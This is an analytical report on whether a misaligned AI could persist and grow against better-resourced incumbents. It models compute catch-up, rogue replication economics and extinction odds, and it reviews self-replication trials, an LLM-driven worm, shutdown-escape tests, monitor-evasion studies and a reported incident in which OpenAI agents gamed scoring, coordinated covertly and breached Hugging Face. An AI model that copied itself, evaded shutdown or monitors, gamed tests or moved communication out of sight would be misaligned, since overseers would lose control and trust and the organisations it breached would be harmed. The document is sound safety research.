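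The same capability therefore reaches the largest investors first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. The paper doesn't calculate how long this takes, but its historical figures allow a rough illustration. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. If the leader spends R times as much as a rival, the rival reaches the leader's present level after

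log₂(R) × 6.5 months

With R at 100, the delay is about three and a half years. For the newcomer with 200 chips against the incumbents' ten million, R is 50,000 and the delay is about eight and a half years, assuming budgets are proportional to chips. If the incumbents also stop it from buying better hardware, it gains only from better algorithms and needs nearly 12 years. Keeping the algorithms secret would lengthen the delay. OpenAI published the details of its GPT-2 model in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that algorithmic advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

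The leader will have moved further ahead by then, and may have increased its spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. As long as more computing keeps producing more useful AI, the newcomer can gain every capability the incumbents once had and still never catch up.

Greater resources give less of an advantage when performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget can hardly do better. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, others can catch up. Nobody knows whether skills such as hacking, persuasion or weapon design have a ceiling. If they do, a misaligned AI could eventually match the incumbents' best AIs at them.

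Incumbents at the ceiling would still have more hardware, so they could run more copies of their AIs or run them faster. Shulman had this situation in mind when he allowed that a latecomer's technology might catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that a small lead can bring large rewards where two sides compete directly, as in high-speed trading. They also think some technologies may favour the attacker so strongly that neither numbers nor a small lead is enough for defence.

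### Models that anyone can download

The delays in the last calculation apply to a newcomer that trains its own model. If it can steal or download a model instead, it skips training, which is the most expensive step.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at around three months.

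Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. The difference may arise because developers train on public questions or tune their models to do well on them. If so, the private tests are the better guide.

Cyber skills matter most to an AI that has to take or hold computers. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in these skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports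 that Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but all the estimates in months are under a year.

That lead is surprisingly short, given who owns the chips. The five American companies have about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies together. By the illustrative formula above, a 14-fold difference in spending would give a lead of about two years. The real gap might be smaller for several reasons. The American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models. Chinese companies rent computing abroad, which the ownership figures don't include. Developers also learn from one another's published work and models. Whatever the explanation, owning a large majority of the world's chips hasn't given these companies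 a long technical lead.

Incumbents could lengthen the lag by stopping new releases of model weights, if they controlled every developer able to train a leading model. However, Pilz and colleagues describe past releases as irreversible. Restricting data-centre chips would also become less effective over time, because models that fit on a consumer graphics card have been matching the best models within a year, as Epoch AI reported in 2025.

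A half-year lead may still be decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the same gap in months would then become a much larger gap in ability. A company a few months ahead at that point could end up with AI that no competitor's system can resist. The open-weight lag would then protect the incumbents far better than it does today, but one of them would also become extremely powerful.

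### The price of permanent exclusion

If the incumbents doubt that they can defeat a misaligned AI, they may try to stop anyone from building one. Barten points out that people would need rules for this even after solving alignment, since many actors could run a powerful AI without safety measures, on purpose or by mistake. The same rules could keep advanced AI from everyone, including the leading companies. If people could maintain such a ban, they would be safe from misaligned AI without having solved alignment.

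Keeping the rules effective would become harder as training became cheaper. If costs halved every six and a half months, as in the illustration above, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $100,000 five and a half years later. Regulators who began by watching a few dozen large data centres would have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses, and eventually perhaps every home with a powerful computer.

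One commenter under Barten's post objected that a system able to prevent unauthorised AI everywhere, forever, would have to be more stable than any state in history. It would need so much surveillance and force that its rulers could also use it against dissidents or to enrich themselves. Democracies divide power because they can't count on good rulers, and the commenter couldn't see how to build an enforcement system that worked against AI but was useless for anything else. Barten replied that societies restrict industries and researchers all the time, and that he expected democracy and free expression to survive. He also said he didn't want to ban AI that companies could show to be safe. His reply may be fair for the first few years of regulation, when the rules would apply mainly to large data centres. It is less convincing once the rules have to cover cheap computers, and Barten didn't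 propose a design that would prevent abuse.

A pivotal act would concentrate power more suddenly. Another commenter called it unacceptable for one laboratory to impose such an act on all of humanity, whatever its reasons. A defender replied that the idea is meant to make people plan one specific, limited use of an early AI, so that they don't have to trust its judgement about everything else. Such a plan would reduce the risk from the AI, but it wouldn't give anyone else a say in the decision. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, because they will fear what happens once others have AGI too. Barten adds that one act might not be enough, since an AI that melted all the GPUs might have to keep destroying every new kind of hardware that could replace them.

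Cotra worries about the people who would be left in charge. If only one company's AI were good enough to defend against AI, the police and the armed forces would depend on that company, and its chief executive could secretly train the AI to be loyal to him. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. Selling the models would spread power more widely, but it conflicts with excluding a misaligned AI, which could buy them too if it had money or a human accomplice.

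Permanent exclusion is also hard to maintain because small risks of failure add up over time. If an enforcement system has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to about 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is still only about 37 per cent. How much a breakdown matters depends on what else protects the incumbents. If Shulman is right about the resource gap, a misaligned AI that appeared during a brief lapse would still be far too weak to win, and the incumbents could restore the rules afterwards. But if Barten is right that attack beats defence, a single lapse could be enough for such an AI to defeat them permanently.

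## How could a misaligned AI keep running and grow on scattered resources?

If the incumbents can't keep a misaligned AI out altogether, it still has to keep at least one copy running. To get beyond hidden survival it also has to grow, and it could manage to survive without managing to grow.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that learn to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that a self-sustaining population outlives its original task. It argues that nobody could then enforce a shutdown everywhere, because no organisation has authority over all the systems involved. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also says there would be no single off switch. Both papers are about today's internet, where many separate organisations run the machines. Aligned AIs that controlled most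 data centres and networks would have authority over far more of these systems, though still not over every home and office computer.

### Paying its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence that an AI agent could reach.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | Ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
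| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the host or account it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3 | Set up copies on new machines and carry on from there | Taking down copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also change its methods and code when conditions change | The same, while keeping up with the changes |

These agents pursue goals that their developer gave them, such as earning money, so they aren't necessarily misaligned. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that sceptics similarly say the agents behind this summer's incidents were working towards goals set by humans. But even without an agenda of its own, an agent told to keep earning has a reason to stay running after its developer wants it to stop.

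An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

A misaligned AI would have to pay to run its model, use outside tools, rent computers and storage, cover transaction fees, and repeat failed work. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that, according to its builder, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose developer puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 a week left for its other expenses.

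The surplus also determines how fast the agent can pay for new copies. If each copy needs four weeks of running costs ($672) in advance, the agent can afford one every 21 weeks. If it earned $400 a week, it could afford one every three weeks. A small change in income can therefore greatly change how fast the population grows, and an agent that only just breaks even can hardly replace lost copies.

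There is little evidence that agents can support themselves on scattered resources for long. Qu and colleagues point to a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is weak evidence of what they can earn now. The paper also describes problems that may last longer, including small errors that build up over long tasks and the risk that an agent that modifies itself will damage abilities it already had.

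Competition with the incumbents would make it even harder for a misaligned AI to earn enough to keep running. If aligned AIs do most of the world's digital work, prices will fall towards their costs, and they run better models in large, efficient data centres. A newcomer on scattered machines could lose money on every legal job. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never planned that, but crime also gives people a reason to look for the agent. They argue that an agent only has to be profitable in a narrow field or for some of the time, in reply to the objection that self-sufficiency is too difficult.

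### Starting copies faster than they end

A level 3 agent can lose individual copies and carry on. Qu and colleagues give the condition for its survival as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where the first term is the rate at which new copies start and the second is the rate at which defenders take copies down. This is a condition on averages, and a small population can die out through bad luck even when it is met.

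A simple birth-death model shows how likely that is. Suppose each copy starts new copies at rate λ and ends at rate μ, and let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The first thing to happen to the copy is either that it ends, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or that it starts a second copy, with probability λ/(λ + μ). In the second case, both copies' lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

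q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out. If copies start at a rate of 1.1 and end at a rate of 1.0, that chance is 91 per cent. For n independent copies it is qⁿ, which is 39 per cent for ten copies and under 1 per cent for fifty. *EVOMAL* (2026) uses the same rule to model how an infection spreads among coding agents. Defenders therefore have by far their best chance when there are only a few copies.

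If copies stop running at a higher rate than new ones start, the population is certain to die out, but this can take a long time. A population of ten thousand copies would take about 74 weeks on average to die out if, for each existing copy, new copies started at a rate of 1.0 a week and copies stopped at a rate of 1.1 a week.

In this model, copies either die out or keep multiplying. A population could stay small only if something slowed its growth as it got larger. Detection could do this, since a larger population uses more machines, makes more payments and leaves more traces. Suppose the takedown rate per copy is 1.0 when there are hardly any copies and rises by 0.1 for every thousand. If each copy starts new ones at a rate of 1.1, the population levels off at about a thousand, or at about 500 if the takedown rate rises twice as steeply. Defenders who respond only to what they happen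 to notice could therefore leave a hidden population in place for a very long time, although one that levels off at a few dozen copies could still die out by chance.

### Copies that fail together

The figure of under 1 per cent for fifty copies understates the AI's risk of dying out, because it assumes that each copy fails separately. In practice, many copies may depend on the same thing. Suppose the fifty copies run on five accounts, and a host that discovers one copy closes the whole account. If accounts start and end at the same rates as single copies did, fifty copies are no safer than five, and the chance of dying out rises to 62 per cent. With all fifty on one account, it is back to 91 per cent.

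Copies that share a model have a similar weakness. If they all rent it from one company, the company can cut them all off, and if they all run the same downloaded model, a way of recognising one copy may work on the rest. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a single cause ends every copy, the chance over ten years is about 40 per cent, however many copies there are. Ordinary software can also fail all at once. Ortutay recalls that one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world because so many organisations relied on the same few providers.

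Money can be another shared weakness. An AI has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult, so Qu and colleagues expect such agents to depend on sellers that accept cryptocurrency. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. Giving each copy its own wallet removes that control, but also the developer's profit. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the first such agents to use shared wallets, or a mixed system in which copies pay the developer part of their surplus.

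An AI could protect itself by giving its copies different models, hosts and sources of money. But a copy that runs on a different model may not have the same aims, and groups of copies that keep apart can't easily share money or discoveries. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usual arguments that malfunctioning AIs would be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence. The independence of scattered copies is an assumption of this kind, and it may well be false.

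### When numbers help

Working together might also make copies better at obtaining resources. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of N agents that repeatedly makes a joint attempt to gain access to more computers. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. It grows if

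κ × p(N) > μ

The authors assume that larger groups succeed more often, because their members can search for opportunities in different places and pool what they find. If a group of 16 succeeds with probability p₁₆, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₆) × (N/16)^(−β)

where β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its previous value. Even so, a population of more than about 463 grows, while a smaller one shrinks. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after a biologist who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

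Testing a few agents could therefore give false reassurance about thousands. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of 16 or fewer.

The threshold also helps defenders, because a population that falls below it keeps shrinking even if defenders do no more than before. The threshold is very sensitive to how many copies they remove. If they raised losses by half, so that the agents needed a 30 per cent success rate, the threshold in the example would rise from 463 to about 21,000. It is also very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Halving β would raise the threshold from 463 to about 13,000.

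The model assumes that the fraction lost stays constant and that resources never run short, so a population above the threshold grows without limit. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model so that the fraction lost rises with population size, which can reverse this result. If κ is 1, so that success doubles the population, the fraction lost in their example is 20 per cent. If every thousand agents added three percentage points to that, the population would shrink at any size, because collaboration would improve the agents' chances too slowly to make up for the extra attention they attracted.

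### Rogue agents inside AI companies

An AI could also persist on its own developer's computers. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models.

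METR concluded that the AI agents it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were good at engineering when progress was easy to check, but much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent, all of which an AI in hiding would need. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

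METR's assessment is better evidence than a model with invented rates, but it describes agents from one month in early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. The companies could withhold information or leave the project without anyone announcing it, although METR stood by its conclusions. The assessment covers machines that the companies own and can inspect. An AI running elsewhere would be harder to investigate, but it would lose the large amounts of computing power that companies give their agents.

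### Hiding, improving and accumulating

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself, and accumulate money, allies, computers and robots, and that these three tasks interfere with one another. Large training runs make the AI easier to notice, but without them it has no advantage over other AIs. Accumulating resources also attracts attention and leaves less effort for self-improvement. The AI could alternate between the three tasks, but it would then take longer than a rival with plenty of computing power and no need to hide.

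Training a model with 100 billion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. If each AI chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a misaligned newcomer with 200 chips would need about two years and five months of uninterrupted training. Incumbents with ten million chips could do the same computation in 25 minutes.

Cheap hijacked devices would be far slower. At 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 television boxes in Anthropic's experiment would need about 2.4 million years to do the arithmetic required to train their small model on ten trillion tokens. A million such groups could do it in under two and a half years if they lost no time communicating, but training needs far more communication than home internet connections can handle. According to UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026), small models can already do many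 of the separate steps needed to spread between devices, but they still make mistakes when combining them. Even if they get better at this, spreading would help the AI survive much more than it would help it train a successor.

A commenter on *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since nobody outside companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines knows the details of theirs. The author replied that the companies' data-centre providers presumably know who their customers are. Neither offered measurements of how visible a training run is. These companies are publicly known, but they keep the details of their work secret. A misaligned AI could do the same by passing for an ordinary start-up, renting chips openly while hiding its owner and aims. That would be much easier if it rented from independent companies than from one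 of the incumbents that inspects what its customers run.

The AI might also improve without a large training run. It could write better tools, learn from experience or find a more efficient way to use its chips. It could even download a newer open-weight model at almost no cost, which would bring it to within months of the best closed models. But the newer model wouldn't share its aims, so the AI would have to align that model with them before handing over its work.

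The conflict is weakest for an AI that hides only its aims. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* considers an escaped AI less dangerous than one that pretends to be aligned and helps the owner of a large AI company gain power. Such an AI can train on the company's chips and accumulate resources openly, because its owner wants it to. It would be one of the incumbents' own systems, so keeping newcomers away from chips would not stop it.

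### Hidden factories

An AI that depends on other people's chips can grow only as far as it can buy or steal more of them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which AIs avoid this limit by building hidden factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary. Those AIs are obeying people who ordered them to take over. A misaligned AI would need the same factories but might have nobody to buy land, sign contracts or explain the construction to people nearby.

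The scenario assumes robots that can do nearly all the work of construction, mining and repair. The post's only support for this is that robotics is improving rapidly. The scenario also assumes that the factories can make everything they need. Suppose a plant weighing 1,000 tonnes can make 99 per cent of its own parts by weight and has to buy the rest. Its first doubling requires 10 tonnes of purchased parts, and its tenth requires about 5,000. Advanced chips would probably be among the last parts the plant could make for itself, and they are the parts the incumbents can most easily refuse to sell.

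A larger operation is also harder to hide. Almost all the electricity that a factory or data centre uses ends up as heat. The world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, so a hidden rival using even a tenth of that would have to release about a gigawatt of heat unnoticed. Building underground hides the machines, but the heat still has to be released. Sites far from Earth would have no one nearby to notice it, but the AI would first have to get its equipment past incumbents who watch for launches.

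The last requirement is speed. A factory that starts with one megawatt and doubles its power every year would take about 13 years to reach 10 gigawatts. If the incumbents also doubled every year, the factory would be no closer to catching up than when it started. The post assumes that the hidden AI improves exponentially and that whoever attacks first will probably win. One commenter objected that those who have powerful AI early could use the same first-strike advantage to prevent rivals from appearing. The author agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but expected ethical people to hesitate and ruthless ones to act first. Incumbents who hesitated to attack could still spend those 13 years looking for the factory.

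## What have tests and real incidents shown?

Nobody has seen an AI build a hidden factory, but researchers have tested some of the smaller steps a misaligned AI would have to take. It would have to get access to a computer, copy itself onto it, and keep running while somebody was looking for it. Recent models can often break into undefended computers and install copies of themselves there. There is much less evidence about whether they could last against a defender, and most of it comes from one incident in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

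### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports more than a thousand trials run by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In each, an agent had to break into a server, copy a model's weights and the software needed to run them, and start the copy. A trial counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out trials in which the model refused to take part.

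| Model | Got full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so the Claude agents copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three Qwen models copied their own weights.

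Claude Opus 4 got full control of the server in all 36 trials but produced only two working copies. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but it produced 29 working copies in 36 trials. Copying was harder for these models than breaking in, but they improved at it quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, produced no working copies, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced one in 33 per cent of trials.

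Counting refusals would lower some of these figures a great deal. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 trials and produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of the 124. But refusals don't offer much protection. The researchers could often get round them by rewording the task, and anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. A misaligned AI trying to spread would have no reason to refuse.

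The researchers tested whether a copy could make more copies, using four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second and copied itself there, the new copy did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

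That demonstration doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. With one try at each step, the model would make all three copies about once in a thousand attempts, but an agent that can keep trying is much more likely to succeed.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) show how much retrying helps in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but the worm in this study used a small open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained full control of 23 machines, installed itself on 20 of them,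 and produced about five generations of copies.

Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to break in succeeded. Most failures came from errors in the attack code, even when the model had found the right weakness. But when one copy failed, other copies could try the same machine, and they often approached it differently.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a copy 88 per cent of the time. That is much higher than the Qwen models' success rate in Palisade's trials, but Guan and colleagues gave the worm ready-made tools that did most of the installation. An AI without such tools would have to write them, which could take many attempts, but all its copies could then use them.

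In the seven-day runs, the worm counted as having installed itself if it copied only its own software. The model it depended on ran on a pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In separate trials on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed both the software and the model in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

Only five of the 33 machines on the network represented computers with GPUs, so most copies of the worm would have depended on those five to run the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm had no single point of failure, because copies could switch to another GPU machine and recapture any that defenders had cleaned. But nobody cleaned any machines during the experiment. A defender who cleaned all five GPU machines at once could have left the remaining copies without a model, unless the worm also controlled GPUs somewhere else.

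### What an undefended network leaves out

Neither experiment included a defender. Palisade's servers had no firewall and no software to detect attacks, and each stored login details in a place where real servers rarely keep them. In the worm experiment, every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The results therefore don't show how well a stealthier worm would do, or how quickly a competent security team would stop this one.

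*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that an AI might copy itself much faster than security teams could remove the copies. Making a copy took between 30 and 60 minutes, whereas the typical company needs ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that the paper cites. If each copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6 per cent of the time, it would produce a new copy about every 17 hours, or 14 in ten days, and those copies would be making their own.

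But this calculation assumes an endless supply of servers as easy to attack as the ones in the trials. Each would also need suitable GPUs and enough disk space. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B alone take up about 119 gigabytes. The researchers told their agents which server to attack and didn't test whether the agents could find one on the internet. The researchers think finding servers with both the right hardware and a usable weakness is probably the main obstacle to spreading in the real world.

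Security teams can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the particular weaknesses it exploits. This would be less reliable against Guan and colleagues' worm, which could look for another weakness after one was fixed. When they gave it public information about weaknesses that researchers had discovered after its model was trained, it exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts.

Security teams also rely on records kept by the machines they protect. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to modify itself. Guan and colleagues therefore didn't trust its records of its own activity. They inspected each machine separately and enforced the network's isolation from outside the machines the worm could control.

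### Surviving an automated shutdown

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested what agents do when an automated process keeps shutting them down. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, they gave 21 versions of AI models the job of keeping an online service available, and the agent itself was part of that service. The process repeatedly reduced the number of running copies. Adding copies to the same service helped only until the next reduction. To escape the reductions, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process didn't control.

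Eighteen of the 21 versions started a new copy in at least one trial, but only seven escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70 per cent of trials, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40 per cent. Mistral Small 3.1 started new copies in every trial but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the service that the process was shrinking. The published rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials per model, so small differences between models mean little.

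Some models also made far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80 per cent of trials but escaped in only 20 per cent. For an AI trying to stay hidden, extra copies would use computing power and make the AI easier to notice.

This test is a poor guide to how current models would behave or how long they would last against somebody who was looking for them. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably escape more often. The process in the test was also very easy to evade. It didn't search for the new service, which the agent had permission to create and which a person watching the system could have deleted.

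### The Hugging Face incident

In a technical report, OpenAI describes how agents got past the restrictions on its research computers during tests of their hacking skills. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The computers had monitoring software, and people to respond to its alerts.

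The test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Some of those may be impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198.

The agents communicated through a service that stored software packages, which they used as a message board. In May, during an earlier training run, an agent that couldn't reach a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By July, this had grown into a large organisation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

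Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) call the agents' actions a coordinated "multi-day hack". In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

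The agents reached the internet on July 8 and suspected that Hugging Face stored the answers to their tasks. They found login details that some of its users had accidentally made public, and used them along with weaknesses in its systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took private code and data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

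The group outlasted some of its members. When the agent that had created the message board was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a new agent with more, Axios reports. The new agent then assigned jobs to others. But while the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, their own models still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its tests.

### What continued after people noticed

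Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to the activity several times before OpenAI ended it.

| Date | What people did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop | Agents kept administrator access to the storage service until July 5 |
| July 5 | OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' login details | Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had created a new message board |
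| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | On July 19, agents using a different model found material left by the earlier ones and regained administrator access at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives by July 23, but found one more version running on July 29 |

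In late June, the staff who had found the agents let the test continue, so the agents didn't have to hide to keep going. OpenAI says the incident responders didn't understand how important the message board was. In late May, one of its teams had also seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

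OpenAI took 23 days from the June 27 alert to reach containment on July 20, but it moved much faster once it saw the connection with Hugging Face. An alert on July 19 led to an investigation. The next day, OpenAI found that stolen credentials in its possession matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and it began shutting down the agents' access that same day. The agents' earlier survival therefore shows more about how seriously OpenAI took the warnings than about how well the agents could resist a determined effort to remove them.

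Their return on July 8 had a different cause. OpenAI had repaired the weakness that agents used in June, but it was still running a model trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through unofficial channels. Taking the storage service offline didn't change what the model had learned, and its agents found a new weakness and a new way to exchange messages.

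The agents that regained access on July 19 ran on a different model from the earlier agents, which had left behind a key and some code that together could produce new administrator credentials. The later agents used the key and code, so they didn't need any program that had kept running in secret. If a misaligned AI left similar material in the incumbents' systems, another AI could use it long after the incumbents had deleted every copy of the first.

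The version that OpenAI found on July 29 had received little traffic, and there's no sign that it was hiding. Still, OpenAI overlooked it for nine days after containment began, on computers it owned and was searching. Misaligned copies spread across other people's machines would probably be harder to count.

OpenAI is the main source for these later events. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their findings can't confirm OpenAI's account of the return on July 19 or the shutdowns that followed. But OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

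### Hiding inside an AI company

The July incident broadly fits METR's conclusion from early 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not sustain it against a determined company. OpenAI contained the activity about a day after it began to investigate seriously. The incident doesn't exactly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, though it hadn't authorised what they were doing.

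The incident was also a weak test of whether agents can hide misbehavior. Agents tried to alter their records to hide cheating from the scoring program, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. In the attempts OpenAI examined, the agents also failed to alter the records its monitoring systems used.

METR tested hiding more directly by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI and trying to defeat the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming were private, and monitors with access to them would have caught the plan almost immediately. Companies can often read an AI's equivalent of those notes, because the most advanced models METR studied worked through hard problems in written language.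 METR concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

This protection works only if an AI's written reasoning reflects what it is planning and a person or another system reads it in time. In July, OpenAI's models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scoring program, but OpenAI discovered much of the related behaviour by searching old records after the attack. OpenAI also checked a sample of the agents' work with a review system that it normally offers to customers but hadn't been using in these tests, and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

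METR found similarly uneven monitoring across the companies it studied. The monitoring caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but people could switch it off or fool it. Incumbents that monitored all their agents as well as they monitored some would be harder opponents than OpenAI was in June.

### Did any of the agents want to survive?

An AI could produce all of these results without caring about its own survival. Palisade told its agents to copy themselves, Guan and colleagues designed their worm to spread, and Liu and colleagues told their agents to keep a service running. Liu and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 0 to 70 per cent when they added a threat of termination, and they argue that such threats fundamentally change how models behave. But escaping was also the correct way to follow the instructions, so the result can't show whether the model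 had any other aim.

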